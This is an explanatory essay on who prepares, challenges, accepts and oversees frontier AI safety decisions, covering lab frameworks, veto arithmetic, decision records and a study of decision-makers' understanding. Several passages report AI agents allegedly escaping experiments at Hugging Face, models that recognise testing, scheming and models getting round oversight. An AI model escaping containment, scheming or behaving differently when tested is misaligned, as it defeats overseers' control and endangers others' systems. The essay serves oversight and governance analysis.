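A high-stakes decision involves four jobs: preparing the case for going ahead, challenging that case, accepting the residual risk, and overseeing whoever accepts it. These jobs interfere with one another when the same people do them, which is a problem for a small company that may be tempted to give all four to its chief executive and a trusted engineer.

The engineers who built a system know it best, so they should prepare the safety case. They are poorly placed to challenge it, because they will probably miss the same dangers they overlooked when designing the safeguards. A challenger who also decides whether to accept the risk must weigh it against benefits such as revenue or a head start on a rival, and thinking about those benefits may lead them to stop looking for flaws too early.

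Overseers have to stay out of the decision itself, because a board member who helped approve a release cannot credibly investigate later whether the chief executive rushed it. Overseers can still ask to see what the challengers wrote, order a delay or replace the chief executive.

The Nimrod aircraft had a manufacturer to prepare its safety case, an independent adviser to challenge it and a ministry team to accept the risk, but separating these roles was not enough. Each party also needed the time, the information and a reason to do its job properly.

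### Who holds the roles at OpenAI

OpenAI produces a Capabilities Report on whether a potentially dangerous model has crossed a threshold, and a Safeguards Report on the protections around it. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the Safety Advisory Group reviews both reports, assesses the residual risk and can recommend deployment, more testing or stronger protections to leadership. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the decision.

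The advisory group can therefore challenge the case but not veto it, and executives can overrule the group without breaking any rule. Its members are also OpenAI leaders. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reported in 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal, who had worked at the company for five years, chaired the group, and that its leaders served one-year terms. OpenAI said this rotation balanced continuity with fresh perspectives. It may also keep a chair from growing too close to the people she advises. But a chair who will need another job at the company next year has a reason to avoid antagonizing its executives.

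The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI said in September 2024 that the committee, together with the full board, could delay a release over safety concerns. That is a veto, but the committee can use it only on problems it hears about in time.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company meets Californian and European law. Under the framework, staff write down why they consider a model's residual risk acceptable. They draw on the advisory group's recommendations and on outside experts "as available and appropriate", so OpenAI chooses when to invite an outside challenge.

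In its post of 18 November 2026, OpenAI described the safety reviews that a model must pass as it moves from research to internal use and then to public release. At each stage, the company judges whether the combined protections are strong enough for what the model can do and access. It also evaluates, during training and again before deployment, how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from the model's reasoning and actions. The board committee's role in these reviews is worded as loosely as the advisory group's. OpenAI wrote only that the committee "may" oversee the judgments, so the published rule does not guarantee that anyone outside leadership sees each one.

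### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Under the version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied in May 2025, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was in charge of carrying out the policy, decided together whether a model's safeguards were strong enough. Staff prepared reports on the model's capabilities and safeguards, and colleagues commented on them. Before going ahead, the two executives had to share the material with the board and with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which appoints some of the board's members. This gave the board and the Trust a chance to object, but the executives did not need their consent. The officer at the time, Jared Kaplan, was also Anthropic's chief science officer, so one of the two people deciding had a stake in the research. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular Risk Reports.

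Google DeepMind ties release more closely to a safety case. Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, DeepMind makes a model that has reached a "critical capability level" (its term for a capability threshold) generally available only after a governance body has found the safety case adequate. It reviews some large-scale internal deployments in the same way. An earlier version of the framework names several councils that might approve the company's response to a dangerous capability, including its AGI Safety Council. A council can bring in more expertise than two executives, but with a council it is harder to say afterwards who accepted the risk.

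### Warnings without authority

Many people who notice a problem hold none of the four roles. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a reprint of a New York Times report, describes two OpenAI employees who emailed executives months before the Hugging Face break-in, worried that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. According to the employees, the company did not add any security in response.

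An OpenAI spokesman said the company took such reports seriously and had internal channels for them. The newspaper did not name the two employees, but its reporters had seen the messages. Nobody can tell whether better monitoring would have prevented the break-in, but the warning went to executives who were defending a launch date, and nobody was required to consider it independently of that date.

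People may also hesitate to raise a concern if they think they could lose their jobs for it. In October 2026, OpenAI defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. The company said they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, according to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. The three published a letter addressed to OpenAI's board, its Safety and Security Committee and its Safety Advisory Group, among others.

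According to Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, OpenAI suspected the researchers of leaking details of its model designs to an outside safety researcher, and some of them had used disappearing messages in their chats with that person. The researchers dispute OpenAI's account. They say they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled, and that they had raised concerns internally about new designs that could make models harder to understand or control.

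An outsider cannot settle this dispute. A company may have good reason to dismiss someone who leaks its secrets, even if that person has raised safety concerns. But colleagues who see only the dismissal may conclude that dissent is dangerous. A written explanation of the dismissal, checked by someone who did not make the decision, would protect both the employee and the company's credibility.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training

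OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, a set of guidelines dated 28 September 2026, proposes a more deliberate way to gather objections. The company wrote that "structured safety documentation should be required" before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, that documentation would amount to a safety case.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out that the guidelines cover reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to codify the practices. The guidelines therefore describe the company's aims, and nobody can yet hold it to them the way a plant operator can be held to a licence.

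The blogger thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, outlined the operational and investigative parts:

- Someone writes dissents in the form of pre-mortems.
- The research lead, the Head of Safety and the Chief Scientist approve the run.
- The company assigns accountability, shares information internally and carries out audits.
- Staff can pause a run or return to an earlier version of the model.
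- The documentation covers the residual risks.
- Staff escalate misalignment incidents further as they get more severe, look for the root cause, write a post-mortem and later disclose what happened.

In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a project has already failed and work out how. Before a training run restarts, the writer of a required dissent might imagine that it is three weeks later and the model has escaped its sandbox, then look for the most likely way it got out. People often find it easier to explain a failure than to predict one. Writing a required dissent also takes less courage than objecting under NASA's process, where an engineer has to volunteer the objection.

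A pre-mortem, like a safety case, can still become a formality, and it probably has if its dissents never change anything. Its author should come from outside the training team, because someone who has spent months preparing a run will struggle to argue against it. The author also needs the raw test results and the right to question engineers.

Pay and promotion also affect candour. If managers judge a research lead only on whether runs start on time, reporting a gap in the safety case hurts the lead. Performance reviews could also cover the quality of the case, such as whether its premises turned out to be true and whether the lead disclosed its weak points. They should not simply penalise incidents, because that would give staff a reason to hide them. Internal overseers can check whether problems were disclosed or hidden if they have direct access to logs and test results instead of relying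 on the lead's summary.

OpenAI also wants some checks that do not depend on a meeting. The Indian Express reports that the guidelines include blocking thresholds for models that recognise when someone is testing them, and an alert that calls a person on duty and automatically pauses a run before it causes harm. Launch deadlines do not affect an automatic pause, though it cannot take subtle arguments into account.

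thezvi thinks the guidelines would be a great improvement if OpenAI fully carried them out, but doubts that they would add up to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count it as a misalignment incident when a model attempts something harmful and a safeguard stops it. That is sensible, because an attempt that fails only because of the last safeguard shows that the others have already failed. He would add the board and members of the technical staff to the approvers as well, so that the vetoes do not all sit at one level of management.

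### What several vetoes add

The idea of several vetoes is older than these guidelines. *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a response to OpenAI's first framework, proposes requiring four groups to sign off on a risky deployment and giving each a "big red button" for emergencies. It argues that this arrangement would have prevented the Challenger launch, where the engineers could advise but not veto. The example also shows that it matters who holds the veto, because Thiokol as a company came close to having one, and its managers gave it up when they overruled their engineers.

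To see what extra vetoes do, imagine reviewers who each miss the flaw in half of all flawed cases and wrongly block a tenth of all sound ones. Any of them can stop the release, and they judge independently:

| Reviewers with a veto | Flawed cases that all of them approve | Sound cases that at least one blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 27% |
| 5 | 3% | 41% |

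With three reviewers, the chance that all miss a flaw is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. The chance that all three approve a sound case is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73 per cent, so they block about 27 per cent of sound cases.

Whether extra vetoes are worthwhile depends on how many cases are flawed and how bad each kind of mistake is. If 20 cases in 100 are flawed, moving from one veto to three stops another 7.5 flawed cases and blocks about 14 more sound ones. The extra vetoes are worthwhile if approving a flawed case is more than about 1.8 times as bad as blocking a sound one. This condition is easy to meet when the flaw could lead to a catastrophe and a block means a two-week delay, but harder to meet for routine updates.

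Under a majority vote, by contrast, two approvals out of three are enough, so a reviewer who spots a danger that the other two miss is outvoted. The panel wrongly blocks fewer than 3 per cent of sound cases, but it approves half of all flawed ones, which is no better than a single reviewer.

All of this assumes that the reviewers judge independently. If they all rely on a briefing that leaves out the only data showing the flaw, they may all miss it. In the worst case, three reviewers approve 50 per cent of flawed cases, the same share as one reviewer would.

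Partial overlap is almost as damaging. Suppose the briefing hides the flaw in 40 out of 100 flawed cases, and each of three reviewers misses it in 10 of the other 60, so each misses 50 in total. If their mistakes in the other 60 are independent, all three miss the flaw in about 40 of the 100 cases, nearly all because of the briefing. Adding ten more reviewers with the same briefing would not bring that number below 40, but showing one reviewer the raw data might.

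Reviewers may also work less carefully because they know that others are checking. If each then misses 80 per cent of flaws, all three together miss 51 per cent, slightly more than one careful reviewer would. It helps to make each reviewer responsible for something different. The Head of Safety might have to certify that the safeguards work, and the research lead might have to certify that the tests used the final version of the model.

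A team whose case fails can also resubmit it. If the reviewers start afresh each time, a flawed case with a 12.5 per cent chance of approval has a 49 per cent chance of being approved at least once in five attempts. Reviewers should therefore see the earlier objections, and the team should have to show what it has changed. A veto is meant to prompt changes that answer the objection, so blocking a sound case usually delays the project rather than ending it.

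### "No evidence of danger" and "danger cannot be ruled out"

These reviewers still need to know what would justify blocking deployment. Two rules sound alike but lead to different decisions. One lets the developer go ahead if there is no evidence of danger, while the other requires it to treat the system as dangerous unless it can rule danger out.

The rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but can lead to different decisions when it is uncertain. Suppose a risk of serious harm above 1 per cent would be unacceptable, and experts put the risk somewhere between 0.2 and 5 per cent. The first rule permits release because the estimate does not show that the model is too dangerous. The second requires the developer to add safeguards or wait, because the estimate does not show that the model is safe enough either.

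A rule that permits release when there is no evidence of danger rewards weak testing, because developers who test less thoroughly find fewer problems. Requiring extra safeguards until good tests show they are unnecessary gives developers a reason to test well.

OpenAI has applied the cautious rule to some models, treating them as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. It also treats the results of a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, because better tools and methods may later draw more out of the same model. A low score on some of its tests can help rule out a dangerous capability, but a high score does not prove that the model has one. The final determination is a "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, so leadership still has a good deal of discretion.

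Anthropic made the best-known early decision of this kind in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). The ASL-3 safeguards included stronger protection against theft of the model's weights and measures to stop people using the model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic applied them as a precaution while testing continued. It had not established that the model needed them, but it could no longer clearly rule out the need, as it had for earlier models.

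The precaution did not stop the release. In practice, a finding of "cannot rule out" often determines which safeguards a developer must use, so the rule can be strict about evidence without blocking every new model. This works only if suitable safeguards exist. If nobody knows how to make a model safe at a given threshold, the rule requires the developer to wait.

The cautious rule, taken literally, would block every release, as would a demand for complete safety. A developer therefore needs to say in advance how unlikely the harm must be and what evidence would show that it is that unlikely. Otherwise an executive who wants to withhold a model can use the rule as an excuse, and one who wants to release it can dismiss the rule as unworkable.

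### When waiting is worth its cost

A simple calculation can help to set the limit. Let a serious failure cost 1,000 units and a delay cost 10. If *p* is the chance that releasing now leads to the failure, the expected loss from releasing is 1,000 × *p*. If waiting removes the risk completely, the developer should hold the model back whenever

1,000 × *p* > 10, that is, whenever *p* is above 1 per cent.

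Waiting can be better even when a developer is fairly confident that a model is safe. If the chance of failure is 3 per cent, the model will probably cause no harm, but the expected loss from releasing it is 30 units, three times the loss from delaying.

A developer can seldom show from past releases that the risk is below 1 per cent, because that would take 299 comparable releases without a failure, by the formula used earlier for testing controls. The developer therefore has to rely on evidence about this model and its safeguards.

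Waiting seldom removes the whole risk. If it removes a share *r*, the break-even point is 10 ÷ (1,000 × *r*), so the less a delay achieves, the more likely the harm must be before waiting pays:

| Situation | Hold if the chance of harm is above |
|---|---|
| Waiting removes the whole risk | 1% |
| Waiting removes half of it | 2% |
| Waiting removes a fifth, because rivals release similar models anyway | 5% |
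| Waiting removes all of it, but the company counts only a tenth of the harm | 10% |

The last row is a reason for having overseers. A developer bears all the losses from a delay, but much of the harm from a bad release falls on people who had no say in it. Executives who try in good faith to minimise the company's own losses would therefore accept ten times the risk that society should. An overseer who represents the public, or a law that makes the company pay for the damage, brings the company's risk limit closer to society's.

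The same conflict arises over training. thezvi quotes Sean Heelan, who describes OpenAI's position as that its training must go ahead and it will try to minimise incidents. Heelan says outsiders expect a guarantee that the training will not interfere with anyone else's systems, and if that is hard to give, that is the lab's problem. thezvi would accept some expected damage if it stayed well within OpenAI's ability to pay, and if OpenAI did pay. He thinks unbounded damage could be very different, and the calculation supports this view, because no realistic loss from delay would then justify going ahead.

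The numbers in such a calculation are guesses, and an executive can reach almost any answer by choosing them. They are most useful when the developer writes them down before the test results arrive. If the estimated loss from delay then rises from 10 to 50 in the week of the launch, someone can ask the developer to explain the change.

### Anthropic's dropped pause pledge

The third row of the table contains the main argument against pausing alone. In the Responsible Scaling Policy it first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if its safeguards could not keep up with its models. The rewritten policy, in effect since 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause on its own if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

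It argued that if careful developers stop while others carry on, those with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful ones lose influence. This argument is strong when a rival is only weeks behind, because a pause then delays the danger only briefly and may leave the company that paused with less money and fewer researchers to work on safety.

Chris Painter of METR warned at the time that without fixed limits, danger might grow gradually, with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Every developer can make the same argument about the others, so several companies may continue even though all would prefer that everyone stopped. The company that wants to continue also judges whether its own lead is large enough.

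OpenAI had allowed itself a similar exception in April 2025. If another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI might adjust its requirements. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, admit publicly that it was making an adjustment, and assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level. The public admission is the most useful condition because outsiders can see whether OpenAI has made it, while they have to trust the company's judgement on the others.

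A company can still pause after dropping a pledge, as Anthropic did when it later delayed pretraining. But the pledge had given outsiders a standard to hold Anthropic to when pausing was inconvenient. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since made a similar point. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports his argument that even one company backing out of its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk.

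### Proposals for shared rules

If a developer loses out by being careful alone, a rule that applies to all developers should reduce that disadvantage. Amodei and OpenAI both moved towards such a rule in 2026. *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (Turan, 2026) reports that Amodei wrote in June that the US government should be able to block or reverse the release of models that do not meet high safety standards, as it can with aircraft. This would place the burden of proof on the developer by law. In September, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane, called for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do (*The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, 2026).

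Amodei published a broader plan three days after Lehane. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* lists its steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, common standards and limits among developers in democratic countries, and then an attempt at global coordination. Sam Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier AI development. Several members of Congress were less satisfied. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Ro Khanna demanded a ban on self-improving AI, and civil and criminal liability. Ted Lieu asked Amodei whether he would certify that Anthropic could turn off its models and agents, now and in the future.

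On 30 November 2026, Amodei set out what he wanted in legislation. According to InfoCom, he proposed five rules:

1. Companies would assess the risks of training and using models internally, as well as of releasing them.
2. Government agencies or licensed third parties would carry out mandatory tests.
3. Outside evaluators would have the same kind of access as employees.
4. Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to improve future models.
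5. Authorities could block training or deployment if a model's abilities passed set limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

The fifth rule amounts to an outside veto with the burden of proof on the developer. Companies that met the minimum requirements would still be liable for harm. Anthropic plans to try the waiting period, but for 14 days. The shorter trial fits the argument about competition, since each day of waiting hurts a company more when its rivals don't have to wait. It will also provide less evidence of whether evaluators could find a serious problem in the longer period.

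A few hours later, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*. It asked developers to prove their safeguards at each capability threshold and proposed limits, which could change over time, on how far AI may surpass people. For the first threshold, OpenAI would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. The company complained that it was making important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards, and said its pause in September had come at "a real competitive cost".

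The two proposals agree on where the burden of proof should lie but differ on who would enforce it. InfoCom notes that OpenAI's text does not say how the limits would be enforced or what governments would do. Perplexity, the measure OpenAI favours, is hard to compare between laboratories, and outsiders cannot verify the values OpenAI published because they come from internal code. A company that reports its own distance from a threshold has some of the same power over the rule as a company that wrote it.

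OpenAI accepts that interpreting even shared standards will always require some judgement. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* describes a post on AI that improves itself, in which the company wrote that nobody should pursue the fully autonomous form "unless and until it can be done safely", and that international standards could define high-quality evidence. Until such a definition exists, two developers could apply the same threshold to the same test results and reach opposite decisions.

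Some critics reject the whole approach. Representative Greg Casar, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has proposed a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders. Amodei maintains that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states must not build it first, though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. Unlike a threshold rule, a permanent ban would never let a developer go ahead, however much evidence it brought. That makes sense only if one believes that people could never reliably tell a sound safety case for such a system from a flawed one.

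## What the decision record should contain

The decision record should state the decision, the reasons for it, the alternatives considered and the conditions attached to it. Even a developer with a sound safety case and a clear rule about who decides may be asked a year later why it released a model to 300 customers when it could have started with 40, and the record should contain the answer.

### How the record differs from the safety case

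In the earlier example of a trial with 40 security researchers, the safety case was an argument that the trial would not lead to serious damage outside a sealed network. A reader could accept every step of that argument and still not know why the developer invited 40 researchers when it might have learned as much from ten, why the trial began that month, or who accepted the residual risk.

A trial with 10 researchers, one with 40 and one that starts three months later might all be safe enough, so a sound safety case for one of them does not show that it was the best choice. A decision to withhold a model may need no safety case, but it still needs a record, because a later reviewer will have only the reasons to judge.

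The people who decide should finish the record before access opens. Once they know how a release turned out, they will find it hard to remember how worried they were beforehand.

### What companies already have to write

The closest thing to a decision record in current rules is the EU's Safety and Security Model Report. Companies that sign the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, agree to write this report before they put a model on the market. Signing is voluntary, and artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may show in other ways that they comply with the underlying law, the AI Act. The European Commission can enforce the Act against general-purpose AI models from 2 August 2026, for instance by requesting information or recalling a model.

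Under the heading "Reasons for proceeding", a company must justify in detail why the model's systemic risks, meaning its severe and large-scale ones, are acceptable, and state what safety margins it has left. It must also name the foreseeable conditions in which that justification would fail, describe how it decided to go ahead, and say whether anyone outside the company influenced the decision.

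Most of the remaining report is evidence. The company describes the model, its test results, its safeguards and their limitations, and what it plans to do to the model over the next six months. If no independent evaluator took part in the tests, the company has to explain why the Code allowed that. It also supplies at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that outsiders can see what a score means in practice. If one in a hundred of a model's outputs is faulty, five samples have only about a 5 per cent chance of including a faulty one. The AI Office, the Commission body that receives the report, can ask for more samples.

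A company normally gives the AI Office access to its report by the day of release. If the office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company can take up to 15 more business days to finish describing its tests, but by release it must still hand over an interim report that includes its reasons for proceeding.

The Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, adopts much of this wording. In it, OpenAI commits to documenting "a justification for why the systemic risks stemming from the model are acceptable" and the "reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification may no longer hold". The conditions are more valuable than the justification itself because staff can check them after launch. However, the framework covers models OpenAI has released externally, and internal use only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting round oversight.

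California's Senate Bill 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model or substantially modify one. The report covers matters such as the model's intended uses and the restrictions on them. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part, but the report need not argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. Separately, they regularly send a state office summaries of the risks from using models internally. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, was amended to be close to California's law and also relies on a published framework and a report with each new model.

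Anthropic also writes Risk Reports every three to six months under its own policy of February 2026. Each report explains how the models' abilities, the ways they could cause harm and the company's safeguards relate to one another, and then assesses the overall level of risk. In some circumstances, outside experts review a version with few or no redactions. Because each report covers several models, it can show the combined effect of small updates that looked harmless individually, but it is a poor source for learning why the company approved a particular release when it did.

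### What these documents leave out

None of these documents has to list the options the company rejected. Suppose a company will accept a 1 per cent chance of serious harm and estimates the chance for its next release at 0.9 per cent, so the release passes. If waiting a month to add one more safeguard would have cut the chance to 0.2 per cent with few drawbacks, the company chose badly, but its Model Report need not mention that it could have waited.

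They need not include dissent either. A company could describe how it decided in one sentence, "leadership reviewed the evidence and approved the release", whether the meeting was unanimous or the head of safety objected for an hour. The Code treats open challenge to decisions as a sign of a healthy risk culture, and it suggests anonymous surveys on whether staff feel able to raise concerns. But the AI Office cannot learn from a survey what someone said against a particular release. Its officials could end up like NASA's senior managers before the Challenger launch, who received the endorsements but did not hear about the dispute that preceded them.

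A Model Report can also omit who accepted the risk. Under the Code, companies assign responsibility for systemic risk to suitable executives, but they don't have to name in the report the executive who approved the release.

Most of these documents are also due only when a model is released or on a scheduled date. A developer that restarts a training run after a model escapes, or gives an internal agent access to its payroll, may make its riskiest decision of the year without having to write any of them.

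There are good reasons for some of these gaps. Rejected options can reveal commercial plans, and staff may stop objecting in writing if every objection goes to a regulator. These concerns justify keeping part of the record inside the company, where an authorised reviewer can read it later, but not leaving it unwritten.

### Whether the signer understood

A complete record can still mislead if the person who signed it did not understand it. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (August 2026) that this danger is growing because developers are in a hurry and AI can now write coherent documents that no human has thought through. A good safety case used to be fair evidence that its writers understood the system, but it no longer is if one model drafts it and another summarises it for the chief executive.

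In their method, a decision-maker has to understand four objects:

- the safety justification, which is the claims, argument and evidence that the system is safe enough
- the system in context, which is the system together with the surroundings it will work in
- the decision itself, including its purpose and what follows if it is wrong
- the choice of frame, which is why the organisation is making this decision and not a different one

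The rest depends on the choice of frame. Someone may understand the system, the argument and the stakes perfectly and still answer the wrong question, such as whether to buy an AI agent when better staff training would have solved the problem.

Specialists first write an Understanding Basis, which explains why the available understanding is good enough for this decision. They start from a safety case and check that it is consistent and withstands attempts to defeat it. They also check that evidence supports it, which the paper calls tethering. Finally, they compare it with what people in other fields know and explain anything surprising.

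Another check is for what the philosopher Catherine Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, simplifications that are untrue but close enough to the truth to help. For example, the London Underground map shows distances wrongly, but passengers still find their way. Treating a coding agent as a fast junior programmer may be another. It helps a team think about careless mistakes, but it could mislead them about how many changes the agent can make in an hour. The specialists have to find such simplifications and argue that each is true enough for the decision.

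Barrett et al. also warn of pathological coherence, in which a safety case is consistent only because its writers left out inconvenient facts. The Nimrod safety case, which included a fire suppression system that did not exist, is an extreme example.

The decision-maker then writes a Personal Understanding Statement, claiming that they themselves understand enough to make the decision. They support this claim by demonstrating five capabilities for each of the four objects. The tests below come from the paper's worked example of a robotics company that wants to use a coding agent.

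| Capability | What the signer should be able to do | A test |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Trace how the main claims follow from the evidence | Close the safety case and reconstruct how the agent's code could lead to harm |
| Explain | Put the argument into their own words | Write one page for a production-line operator |
| Predict | Say what would happen to the case if something changed | Write down predictions about changes that an expert has kept secret |
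| Challenge | Find weaknesses in the case | Find planted errors without knowing how many there are |
| Revise | Say how the case would have to change to support the decision | Name the evidence that would reverse the recommendation |

Nobody can reconstruct every part of a large safety case alone. The signer therefore marks which parts they understand directly and which they accept on other people's word, and must say why they trust those people. The chain of trust can be long, with a chief executive relying on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. The paper leaves open how the executive could justify that much trust.

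Finally, the signer lists what they do not understand and judges whether the decision depends on each item. Gaps that do not affect the decision can remain. For each of the others, the signer has to close the gap, give good grounds for relying on someone else, or decline to decide.

### RobotCorp's coding agent

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an invented company, RobotCorp, whose robots work alongside people in places such as car factories and biology laboratories. Its chief executive wants to use Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 to write software faster. The safety team must keep the risk of physical injury very low and the cost of harm from faulty code below $10 million.

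The first proposal was to allow Gemini for general use across the company. The team hoped to rely on a published safety case in which DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning secretly working against the people it serves. The safety case did not transfer well to RobotCorp. DeepMind had written it for use inside Google, under Google's own oversight, which customers do not get with the model. The team also took "severe" harm in the safety case to mean more than $1 billion, a hundred times RobotCorp's limit. Reviewers had found objections to the safety case that nobody had answered.

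The team looked for other decisions that would avoid these problems, and narrowed the proposal to a coding agent for the product development team. They also widened their description of the system to include the robots and workplaces where the code would end up, because faulty code could injure someone years after the agent wrote it. They then listed 18 possible defeaters and left most of them unresolved. For example, the safety case's target was to keep a risk below one in 10,000, but nobody had worked out where that figure came from.

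Next they compared their case with British government guidance on employees who betray their organisations. They had already considered what the agent might do to the code, but the guidance made them notice that the agent might also influence employees, or help a malicious employee reach systems and data. They ran out of time to pursue either possibility.

By the end, RobotCorp's decision had changed from whether to deploy to a much more reversible one: whether to keep paying for the safety work and evidence that a later deployment decision would need. The company's head of product development was to make this decision at an internal project review.

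The team members playing the decision-maker listed what they did not understand. Four of their entries show how the list works:

| Item | How well the signer grasps it | Does the decision depend on it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal design of Gemini 2.5 | Only its role | No, only on how the model performs |
| Faulty code in robots already sold | Partly | Not for further investment, but yes for deployment |
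| Origin of the one-in-10,000 figure | Not at all | Yes |
| Cost of refusing or delaying | Not at all | Yes |

A gap that is harmless for one decision can be reason enough to stop the next, as the entry on robots already sold illustrates. A company would therefore make a serious mistake by copying its list from the investment decision into the deployment decision. Under the method's rule, the last two entries should have stopped even the investment decision, unless the signer could close the gaps or justify relying on someone who had. Those two entries are also the figures someone needs to compare what would be lost by waiting with the chance of harm.

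The team recorded its members' concerns as well as the gaps it found. One member wrote that the argument's apparent completeness was a reason for caution, because a well-built argument can make readers feel they understand it before they do. Another feared that RobotCorp might face an endless series of similar reviews if tests could never establish what the agent was able to do. Few ordinary approval forms have room for such remarks, but a later reviewer would learn a lot from both.

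### How much the trial supports

Four people with different backgrounds did this work over 12 weeks, with help from a team leader and the method's inventor. They designed the tests for decision-makers but did not take any of them. Nobody yet knows whether people who pass such tests make better decisions, or whether a chief executive would agree to take them during launch week.

Some of the tests also look too easy to pass. In one, the decision-maker passes with five correct or well-reasoned predictions out of six. If each prediction is a choice between two equally likely answers, someone guessing would get at least five right 11 per cent of the time. In a few others, the decision-makers mark their own answers.

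The paper's main finding is that the method changed the engineering and the decision as well as documenting them. This fairly describes the trial, but the team narrowed the proposal to product developers after an ordinary review of DeepMind's safety case, before trying most of the newer checks. A conventional safety case might have led to the same change. The comparison with guidance on disloyal employees is better evidence for the method because it revealed dangers the team had missed.

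The list of what the signer does not understand is the part most worth adopting now, because it takes an afternoon and is hard to fill in without thinking. Even team members who had worked on the case found gaps in their understanding when they wrote their statements. If a signer claims to have no gaps in their understanding of a new and complicated system, the reviewer has reason to doubt the claim.

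### Does writing more expose a company?

A company may hesitate to write any of this down because the other side in a lawsuit can usually demand relevant internal documents, and a dissent that predicted the accident is strong evidence that the company knew of the danger. But a careful record may also be the company's best defence. A court deciding whether the company took reasonable care has to consider what the company knew at the time, and a document written then is more convincing than a witness's memory years later.

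The decision record should include an answer to every dissent, because a company that records a warning without answering it is probably in a worse position than one that records nothing. For example, three companies might each release a model after their head of safety warns that a filter is weak, and attackers then get through the filter. The first company wrote nothing down. The second recorded the warning but no reply. The third recorded the warning, explained why it was going ahead, and halved the number of customers until it had tested the filter again. The third may still lose in court if its explanation was poor, but it can show that it took the warning seriously.

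The company that wrote nothing still faces legal risk, because its staff discussed the filter in emails and chats. A court can obtain these too, and they are usually blunter and less complete than a record. Deleting them once a lawsuit is likely can bring further penalties. Sending every discussion of risk through lawyers does not solve the problem either. Legal privilege can protect a request for legal advice, but not the fact that the filter was weak, and if engineers are not allowed to read a warning, they cannot act on it.

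A small calculation shows when writing pays for a company. Suppose that writing a proper record reduces the chance of an accident by a share *r*, because it makes people notice problems, but increases what the company must pay after an accident by a share *k*. The company's expected loss falls whenever

(1 − *r*) × (1 + *k*) < 1.

If the record prevents a quarter of accidents, the company gains as long as the record raises the cost of each remaining accident by less than a third. The case is stronger for society, because the extra payment mostly moves money from the company to the people it harmed or to the state, while each accident avoided is a real gain. The weak point is that nobody has measured *r*, the share of accidents the record prevents. If writing the record never changes a decision, *r* is zero and the record only adds to the company's exposure.

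### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July break-in at Hugging Face, alleging unfair business practices and a public nuisance. No court had ruled on the allegations when IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* described them.

Much of the case concerns the difference between what OpenAI said and what it allegedly did. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company assured the public it ran its experiments under strict control, while it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. If the state proves this, a written safety policy will have helped the plaintiff only because the company did not follow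 it.

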